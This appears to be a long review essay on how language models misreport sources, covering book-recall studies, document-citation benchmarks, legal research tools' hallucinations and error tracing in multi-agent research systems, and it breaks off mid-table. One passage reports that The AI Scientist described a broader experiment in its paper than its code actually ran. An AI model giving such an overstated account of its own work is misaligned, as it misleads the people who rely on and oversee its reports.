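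Another commenter objected that people's memories also change as they learn. The reply was that backpropagation adjusts every part of a network that contributed to an error, whereas changes in the brain are more local and leave distant patterns unchanged for longer. Even if this is right, a difference in how memories change doesn't show that models' memories end up less accurate than people's.

### Exact recall of whole books

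Books make a better test because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce in long, nearly exact passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%.

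These figures cannot be used to rank the models' memories, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue, so it may have stored more than the 4.0% it produced. Claude's result shows that weights can hold almost the entire wording of a novel, which very few people could memorise.

Neither a bestselling novel nor Anthropic's document shows how well a model remembers the wording of a typical source that a user might ask about. The novel's text and quotations from it probably appear many times in the training data, while an ordinary research paper may appear only once or twice. Anthropic deliberately trained the model on the document. According to Anthropic, Claude models also use the constitution to generate further training data, including material meant to help future models learn and understand it.

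It is harder to test whether a model has learned the meaning of a book without its wording. A model may summarise a famous novel correctly because its training data included summaries and reviews of it. To test memory for the book itself, researchers would need to ask about details that the summaries and reviews leave out.

### When a familiar name leads to a made-up answer

If a model has learned little about a source, the best response is to admit it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found one reason models sometimes fail to do so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers a question about a person. They examined *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

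Features linked to declining to answer were active by default, and other features suppressed them when the model recognised a name. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The same mistake can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. It then guessed a paper in the right field.

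This resembles confabulation in people, and it suggests that scope errors are most likely when a model knows a source by name but not in detail. A model should decline to answer if it doesn't recognize the title, and recall the real answer if it knows the text well. Extending the result from people's names to documents is a guess, though, and newer models may work differently.

### How well the five predictions fit

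The second prediction, that wording fades before meaning, fits this evidence worst. Opus 4.5 retained long stretches of exact wording through any later training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly a whole novel. If the erotic example is false, Opus 4.5 lost part of a rule's meaning while keeping an incidental cross-reference elsewhere. A person relying on gist would be more likely to keep the rule's meaning and lose the cross-reference. The prediction could still hold for texts that a model has seen only a few times.

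The false Karpathy paper gives some support to the first and fifth predictions, about lures and errors that lean towards the theme, because it was at least on a suitable subject. It also fits the fourth, since the model confused the work of researchers in the same field. The disputed additions to Anthropic's document would fit the first and fifth predictions too, but they can't count as evidence until someone outside the company can check them. All three predictions would also hold for a system that simply preferred plausible answers.

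None of this work tested the third prediction, that restoring the wording lets a model reject lures. Researchers could easily test it with books by asking a model whether an invented but fitting sentence appears in a particular chapter, first from memory and then with the chapter in its context window. They could do the same with Opus 4.5 and the erotic example if Anthropic released the original document.

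## Naming the right section, page or document

A model can cite a document's real section numbers without having read the sections. Yurii Chudinov tested this in 2026 and described the results in an article for the technology site HackerNoon and a preprint on Zenodo, a repository that does not require review. The test used a technical specification of about 700 pages that Chudinov had written but not published, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Chudinov gave them the full table of contents but the text of only two chapters, then asked 20 questions. The answers to 18 were in sections whose text the models did not have.

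The models often filled in missing details with whatever is usual in the field. When asked how the specification encodes true and false values, models from three companies answered with the bytes 0 and 1, which many programming languages use. The specification requires a single canonical value for each but doesn't name the bytes. Such inventions were easy to spot because Chudinov had deliberately departed from convention in several places. Claude Opus also cited a subsection that does not exist, apparently to fill a gap in the numbering.

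Giving models the full contents list made them say less often that they lacked information. Claude Opus said so for 18 of the 20 questions without the list and for none with it. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, went from 19 to 9. In another comparison, models cited unseen sections 89 times when they had the full list and 15 times when the list covered just the chapters supplied.

The preprint reports a rate of invention of 8% to 28% across ten models, but these figures aren't very reliable. The HackerNoon article defines the rate as the share of claims with no support in the supplied text, yet it reports that 78% to 100% of Opus's claims were fabricated. The preprint's summary mentions ten models but names nine. It also counts 960 runs, although 20 questions, ten models and five conditions would make 1,000. All the questions concern one document, which only its author can check. Chudinov was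 also developing the lookup system that the preprint recommends.

The comparison with the shorter list is more convincing than the rates, because only one thing changes and the effect is large. Although Chudinov presents the experiment as a way to reconstruct confidential documents, it is better evidence of misreporting than of a leak, because the models were wrong on exactly the points where this document was unusual.

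### Right answers with the wrong source

Models usually have the text they are citing, but they can still point to the wrong part of it. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 41 pages each. For each answer, the models had to give the page and coordinates of a box around the supporting paragraph, table or figure. News reports such as The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* are based on this study.

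Another model scored each answer from 0 to 5. A response passed the joint test if its answer scored at least 4 and its citations either clearly supported the answer or matched at least 60% of the essential evidence.

| Model | Average answer mark (out of 100) | Passed for answer and source | Essential pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% | 91.8% |
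| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% |

The first column is an average mark and the second is a share of questions, so the difference between them is not the share of right answers with a wrong source, but we can work out a minimum for that share. If the judge gave whole marks, an answer that failed scored at most 3 out of 5. Qwen3.6-Plus could then have averaged 85.9 only if at least 65% of its answers passed. Both the answer and its citations passed in only 17.5% of responses, so at least 47% had a good answer but inadequate citations. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a minimum of about 9%, and the true figure could be much higher.

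Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Merely imprecise boxes accounted for 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model, and a wrong page or a wrong item on the right page accounted for 35% to 52%. The rest were wrong answers. The "wrong page" group includes responses with no box, so some citations in it were missing rather than wrong.

A model can find the right page and still fail the joint test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited slightly more of the essential pages than Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed the test far less often.

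A model can name the right source in its answer but point to the wrong one. In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates if a contract was extended. It gave the right rates and correctly named the "Contract Optional Years" table in Appendix A as the source, but its citation box enclosed a different pricing table with lower rates. The benchmark may therefore overstate how often models name the wrong section in words.

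Ma and colleagues also found that models answered better when they received only the relevant pages or document. They call this preliminary evidence that models might answer better if they were better at finding evidence. The Decoder made a scope error when it reported that accurate source information "directly improves answer quality".

### Finding the page and finding the passage

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored each step from the page to the answer separately. Models answered 1,124 questions about 273 documents and had to list the relevant pages, the regions on them and the facts they took from those regions. People had marked the correct evidence for every question. The researchers scored regions and facts only on pages the model had correctly identified, so that one error would not affect the next score.

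| Model | Pages | Regions | Facts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4% | 62.7% |

The scores for pages and regions are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. All three models were much better at finding pages than regions. The best model supplied a complete chain of evidence for only 29% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 was the best at finding regions but the worst at everything else, so no single score shows how well a model handles its sources.

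Region scores partly measure skill at drawing boxes. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, wrote 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers and compared models' boxes with boxes drawn by people. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that contains the right paragraph and an equally large neighbour scores 50%, although a reader would find the evidence at once. Most models scored below 40%. Ma and colleagues point out that human annotators for another benchmark, who chose for themselves how much to include, averaged only 50% overlap with one another.

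Very small models do badly even allowing for this. *DocAttriBench* (2026) scores answers and boxes together across seven sets of documents. InternVL3-2B, which has about two billion parameters, answered 42% of questions in one set correctly but got both the answer and the box right for only 0.4%.

### Reading every page

A system can search for the relevant pages or have the model read every page. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in nine models, including some of the newest, using 1,452 questions written by people. Each model was given the three pages top-ranked by a search, every page, or only the pages that annotators had marked as containing the evidence. The table shows the share of questions that each of six models answered correctly, with half credit for partly correct answers.

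| Model | Three retrieved pages | Every page | Only the right pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74.9% | 78.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 66.4% | 53.2% | 73.9% |

Only the top three models clearly did better reading every page than using retrieval. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference, and the other five models did worse reading every page. Even the top three scored 2.3 to 4.8 points higher when given only the right pages, and their advantage from reading every page shrank in documents of more than 100 pages.

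Retrieval may look slightly worse for those three models than it should, because Sourati and colleagues used a weaker search tool for them. That tool placed 83% of the right pages in its top three, compared with 88% for the tool they used with the other models. (These figures exclude questions about charts, which came from single-page files.) The three models scored 35 to 39 points lower when the search missed the right page, so five extra misses per 100 questions would lower their scores by about two points. A better search tool would probably have narrowed their gap but not closed it.

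When a document was longer than eight pages, the models read "every page" in batches and then combined their findings, rather than reading it straight through.

A model can cite the right page and still misreport its contents. The two Gemini models often made errors even when the search had found every page they needed. In 87% of these errors, they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

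*XL-DocBench* (2026) tests models on much longer documents, with up to 2,303 pages for a single question. It scores only the answers, but experts marked the pages containing the evidence so that researchers can tell failed searches from failed reading. The best system, which used GPT-5.4 to search repeatedly, answered 44.0% of the questions correctly. Working directly from the documents' extracted text, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 37.3%.

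Some of its questions had no answer in the documents. GPT-5.4 recognised 71% of these as unanswerable when it worked from the full text, but only 22% as part of MDocAgent, a system that retrieves pages first. The researchers attribute this to partly relevant pages, which lead a model to answer even when the support is missing. Headings may have had the same effect in Chudinov's experiment, since they also suggest that an answer exists. This makes his finding about refusals more credible, though it doesn't support his percentages.

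### Three causes of a wrong label

The model may never have seen the heading of the section it is citing. If the heading is on page 31 and a claim from that section is on page 34, a search that returns only page 34 gives the model the claim without the heading. The model then has to guess the section's name or leave it out.

The label may also disappear when software converts the file or splits it into pieces. Yu and colleagues note that extracting content from a PDF can lose relationships that the page layout conveys. For example, a heading may become an ordinary line of text or end up in a different piece from the paragraphs below it. Shrinking page images causes a similar loss. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels, Qwen3-VL-235B's average answer mark fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its joint score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. They had already shrunk the pages to fit the context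 windows of many of the open models, which may explain part of those models' poor results.

Conversion can help as well. On *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.4 answered 37.3% of questions correctly from extracted text but only 26.9% from page images.

Page numbers are easy to confuse because a page can have two. In a report with 12 pages of front matter, the page printed as 1 is the 13th page of the file. Sourati and colleagues had to separate the two numbers before they could count evidence pages, and Ma and colleagues told models to ignore the printed ones. A model that uses the wrong system will be off by the same amount on every page, so the error is easy to detect and correct.

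The remaining possibility is that the model read the label and attached it to the wrong content. GPT-5.4 probably did this when it cited the contract, because it had the whole document at full resolution, including both pricing tables. The false pairs in the fan experiment were similar. In Chudinov's experiment, models attached real headings to content they had made up.

Few of the correct answers in these benchmarks come from models answering from general knowledge and looking for a citation afterwards. Ma and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the documents, and no model in *VELD-QA* scored above 21.4% when given only the question.

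### Moving a passage to another heading

One way to separate the three causes would be to move a passage and check whether the model cites its new location. None of the studies described here has done this.

To test whether a system can name the right section, a researcher could add a short passage containing an invented fact to two copies of a long document, under heading A in one and heading B in the other. The copies should otherwise be identical, and the passage should suit both sections and contain no clue to its position, such as "as described above". In a separate conversation for each copy, the system would answer a question about the fact and name the section it came from. A system that reads headings and uses them correctly would name A for the first copy and B for the second.

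Comparing the two copies matters because a system can score well on ordinary documents without using headings. Suppose it assigns every claim to the section whose topic fits best. If 90% of claims are in the section a reader would expect, it will name the right section 90% of the time. In the proposed test, it would name the same section for both copies, even though the passage had moved.

When the citation doesn't follow, the researcher would look at what the model actually received:

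- If the heading is missing from the converted text, or splitting has cut its link to the passage, the label was lost in processing.
- If the link survived but the system never opened the part of the document with the heading, the label was never read.
- If the model received the heading and the passage together, it probably attached the wrong label.

As a check, the researcher could repeat the question with the heading directly above the passage. This should correct most errors of the first two kinds but fewer of the third. Chudinov's shortened contents list is the closest test so far, but it removed headings and left the text where it was.

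Source monitoring, which explains how people confuse the sources of their memories, applies only when the model read a label and attached it to the wrong content. It does not apply when the model received a single page without its heading, or a copy that had lost its headings, because the model had no heading to confuse. Even attaching the wrong label is not quite the same as the human error, because the model still has the document in its context window, whereas a person relies on memory.

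GPT-5.4's confusion of two pricing tables fits the fourth prediction, that people mix up similar sources more than dissimilar ones, but it is only one case. The proposed test could examine this by varying the similarity of sections A and B while keeping the distance between them fixed. If models confuse sources as people do, the citation should fail to follow more often when the sections are alike. Varying the number of claims in each section would also show whether the fan effect occurs in real documents.

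## Legal research tools that retrieve before they answer

Lawyers can ask questions in plain English using tools that search a legal database and write answers with links to their sources. These tools are less likely to invent a case because the links lead to real documents, but they can still misreport what a real case decided. The way they select text sometimes contributes to these errors.

### From question to cited answer

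Retrieval usually works in four steps:

1. The system splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and computes an embedding for each one.
2. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for the question and scores every passage by how similar the two embeddings are.
3. It places the few highest-scoring passages in the model's context window, along with the question.
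4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

A common way to score a passage is to multiply each number in its embedding by the corresponding number in the question's embedding, then add the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and one at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A system that keeps the best two doesn't send the last passage to the model.

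The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that resemblance isn't enough in law, because a passage can closely match the question and still come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled.

### General-purpose models

The usual baseline is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested general-purpose models without retrieval on questions about federal court cases. The models, all now old, gave false answers at least 58% of the time. Magesh and colleagues later reported the worst result as 82%, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reported it as 88%.

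More recent figures cover only invented citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number, so a real case cited for something the court never said counted as correct.

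### Testing the commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues also looked for that kind of error. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They also asked GPT-4, which had no database access. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad.

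Eighty of the questions were about general law, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as questions about whether courts in different regions disagreed. Twenty-two contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Legal experts graded every answer by hand, judging first whether it was correct and then whether its sources supported it. An answer was *misgrounded* if it stated the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer might correctly say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for a correct statement. Another person graded 48 of the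 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers. It is calculated from the published percentages, which are slightly uncertain for Ask Practical Law AI.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
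| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal research tools hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, did so largely by not answering. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

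Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. If each word carried the same risk in both tools, Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate at 219 words would become 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%, at 350 words. On this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two error rates.

### A law that the cited case struck down

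One Lexis+ AI answer stated that a new section of Missouri law made it a misdemeanour to sleep or camp on state-owned land without permission. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real decision from 2023. The opinion describes that law, but the answer omitted that the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in the same decision.

Magesh and colleagues traced the error to the part of the opinion where the court sets out the facts and its analysis. Retrieval makes this kind of mistake easy because a question about camping closely resembles a passage that describes a camping ban, while the passage that gives the ruling may not mention camping at all. If the system retrieves only the description, the model receives an accurate description of a law that no longer exists. We don't know whether this happened here, because the tools show users which documents they retrieved but not which passages the model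 received.

A lawyer who followed the link and jumped to the passage about camping would find the ban described just as Lexis+ AI had described it. They would have to read on to learn that the ban was void.

This answer was both incorrect and badly supported, and the study's definitions class such answers as incorrect, not misgrounded. Much of what people would call misgrounding is therefore counted as incorrect. Magesh and colleagues give no separate rate for misgrounded answers, and the often-quoted range of 17% to 33% covers both kinds.

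### Search errors and reading errors

The researchers compared each answer with the documents behind it to identify the likely causes of hallucinations, sometimes more than one per answer. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI.

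One of Westlaw's reading errors concerned *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life. Westlaw stated that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. According to the passage it cited, Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise those rights. This is the same kind of mistake as presenting a senator's opinion as fact, and it occurred even though the cited sentence names the speaker.

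The search errors don't look much like gist errors, which confuse different words with similar meanings. These searches matched terms that looked alike but had different meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues think the name Luther and the repeated word "judge" produced the match.

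Some answers stated a rule too broadly. US courts usually exclude second-hand statements. Federal rules make an exception for a dying person's words about the cause of their death, but only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the exception could theoretically apply to "any case" that met the conditions.

The comparison with GPT-4 is relevant to the third of the five predictions, that people reject false items when they recover the original wording. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes close to testing one model with and without the source text. The hallucination rate was 43% for GPT-4 and 33% for Westlaw's tool, which is consistent with the prediction, but Westlaw's tool also left more questions unanswered. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge, which may have raised its error rate.

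### The vendors' replies

Both companies disputed the results, and Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reprints their first statements. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, and Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used that product for a purpose it wasn't made for. The company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after those results appeared.

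Westlaw's tool then did worse than the others. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied on Thomson Reuters' blog that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask. He thought the study included types of questions that the tool rarely or never received.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, which may explain part of the difference between their results and the company's. They say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in daily use. But Dahn published neither the company's questions nor its graded answers. The two standards may also differ, because the study didn't count an answer without sources as "accurate". Even if we count every incomplete answer as a success, Westlaw's tool succeeded on only 67% of the study's questions.

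LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate but gave no number. It also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by saying that users can follow each link to check the reference. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

The two sides also disagree about how much a wrong source matters when the answer is right. In *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study, Stanford HAI suggests that this kind of error may be worse than inventing a case. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, considers the risk low because a researcher who reads the cited case will notice the error. He adds that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

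Dahn's argument holds for a reader who opens *Miranda* looking for marriage rights, but it is weaker for *Byrd*, where the cited opinion contains a passage that seems to confirm the answer. In several answers, Westlaw also based statements on an overruled case and gave no source for them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law.

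### Newer tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since replaced or updated these products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, finds that evaluations appear slowly while the tools change fast, and that each evaluation covers particular products at one moment.

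The largest recent comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, which tested ChatGPT, three specialised tools and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score and source quality for 40%. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers but struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or depended on specific citations.

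The human group is a useful addition, because Magesh and colleagues had none and a tool that misreports some cases may still be better than the alternative. But the published results don't update the figures for Lexis or Westlaw, because they include neither product. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

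Court decisions show that errors continue, but not how often they occur. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Invented cases and misrepresented ones

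The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves.

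The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools. Part of the fall may be due to delay, because he is still finding older decisions. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The database then grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, but Robert counts only 117 for the whole fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new entries must be from earlier quarters.

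Charlotin records invented cases separately from real cases that a filing misrepresented. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found invented cases in 91% of 342 US entries up to October 2025, but one entry can include both kinds. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made ChatGPT's invented citations famous, lists ten invented items, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The entry for *Coomer v. Lindell* lists four invented items and five misrepresented cases. For *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured a lawyer, Charlotin lists three misrepresented cases and no invented ones.

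The database probably understates misrepresentation, because misrepresented cases are harder to notice than invented ones. Anyone can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to find that it has been misrepresented. If filings contained equal numbers of both errors, and courts caught 80% of the invented cases and 10% of the misrepresentations, the database would show eight invented cases for every misrepresentation.

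Liu and colleagues describe a filing in which a lawyer wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had "emphasized" that people suing for defamation must show exactly what the defendant said. The case is real, but the opinion doesn't address that point. Even lawyers who know there is a problem may not fix this kind of error. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who, after learning that quotations in his filing were false, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

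### What five passages leave out

Retrieval can also misrepresent how much of a document is about a subject. Suppose that 6 of a report's 300 passages mention flood insurance. A user asks about flood insurance, and the tool retrieves five of them. Every passage given to the model then mentions flood insurance, although only 2% of the report's passages do.

A second report might mention flood insurance in 150 of its 300 passages and still produce the same five best matches. The model would then receive identical text for both reports, so it couldn't tell them apart. If it called flood insurance a main theme, it would be right about the second report and wrong about the first. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the five passages don't show how much of the report mentions flood insurance.

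A search for relevant passages overrepresents the topic of the question, and retrieving more passages corrects this only gradually. With a perfect ranking, 20 passages would include all six mentions of flood insurance, which would make up 30% of the retrieved passages. With 60 passages, the share would be 10%. Choosing passages at random would give the right proportion on average, but five random passages would have only about a 10% chance of including any mention.

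The closest human equivalent to these tools is someone who looks up "flood insurance" in an index, reads only those pages and then describes the whole book, though that person knows how many pages they skipped.

Which claims are safe depends on what would make them false:

| Claim about a document | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| It mentions the subject | One passage |
| It gives a particular figure | The passage with the figure, and enough context to know what it measures |
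| It recommends something without exceptions | The recommendation, and every place where an exception could appear |
| The court ruled a certain way | The ruling itself, not only the facts or one side's arguments |
| It mainly argues something | The whole document, or a reliable statement of its main argument by the authors |
| It discusses one subject more than another | The whole document |
| It never mentions something | The whole document |

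A claim that a case doesn't mention something is especially risky because a failed search looks the same as a real absence. One Westlaw answer was that *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case about a ship called the *Hesper*, but the court had expressly relied on that case. Finding a few passages without the name could not have proved the claim, since a single mention elsewhere in the opinion would disprove it.

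Some legal claims can't be verified from a single document, even when the full text is available. For example, whether a ruling is still good law depends on later decisions.

A model can sometimes avoid these errors without reading everything. Ordinary software can quickly check whether the word "Hesper" appears anywhere in a document, although it would miss references to the case that don't use the name. A retrieval system could also give the model the number of matching passages. If the five passages on flood insurance came with a note that only 6 of the report's 300 passages mention it, the model would have good reason not to call it a main theme.

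## Research agents that work from their own notes

In a deep research system, several models, called agents, divide the work of searching the web and writing a long report with citations. Unlike the model in a legal research tool, the agent that writes the report often sees little more than the other agents' notes on the sources.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the roles common to these systems. A searcher retrieves web pages and reduces them to summaries or verbatim snippets. Researcher agents combine this material into notes with citations. An orchestrator directs the work and turns the notes into the final report, often without returning to the pages. Anthropic's Research feature similarly has a lead agent and several search agents, plus a separate agent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research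 agent*.

A mistake in a note looks like any other statement to the next agent. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that in later steps, an agent treats everything in a summary as established, whether or not it happened. An agent could also confuse its own words with a source's, much as models did in the reality-monitoring tests.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents keep the wrong records, logging which searches they ran and which pages they opened but not which passage supports which claim. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It planned to repeat a test with several settings. Later versions of its code effectively used only one, but its paper still described the broader test, overstating the scope of the system's own work.

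### Citation accuracy in public systems

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research products. Their paper, *DeepTRACE*, reports results as of 27 August 2025. The questions included 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each one. Citation accuracy was the share of citations whose source supported the statement it was cited for.

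The deep research products had citation accuracies of about 40% to 80%. GPT-5's was highest at 79.1%, followed by YouChat (72.3%), Copilot (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). The lower end of the range is uncertain because Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

Reportedly, no listed source supported 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. The first figure is hard to believe, because both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

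The judge was only moderately reliable, as its decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones in 100 checks. The same model powered the best-scoring product, although the judge gave GPT-5's ordinary web search a citation accuracy of only 31.4%. Because Venkit and colleagues compared finished answers with web pages, they could not tell whether an error began in the search, the notes or the final writing.

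### Tracing an error to one agent

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the origin of errors by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. Their method relies on entailment checks, which test whether a passage, if true, makes a claim true. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) goes through four steps and stops at the first failure:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
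2. It removes passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only passages whose citations also appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

A researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the note correctly but dropped the citation, which made the sentence an uncited output. Another report credited figures on central banks' reserves to a different World Bank document from the one cited in the note. This counts as insufficient citations under the method, but it is also a mix-up between similar sources, the kind of scope error the fourth prediction describes.

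A hallucination in this sense can be true. One orchestrator added details about a Japanese study of food safety that were in none of its notes, but some of those details were in the study itself. The model may have recalled them from its weights.

The method traces an error in the final report by applying these steps first to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator represented its notes correctly, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

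People labelled 50 sentences from one of the systems to check the judge. Two annotators labelled each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement works out to about 0.37, so the judge did much better than random labelling but still disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.71, so some of the labels were difficult for people too. Because of both kinds of disagreement, small differences between agents mean little.

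### Summarising one page or several

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, with about 110 to 200 sentences per agent. The table leaves out AI-Q's planner and the copied snippets.

| System | Agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, several pages at once | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
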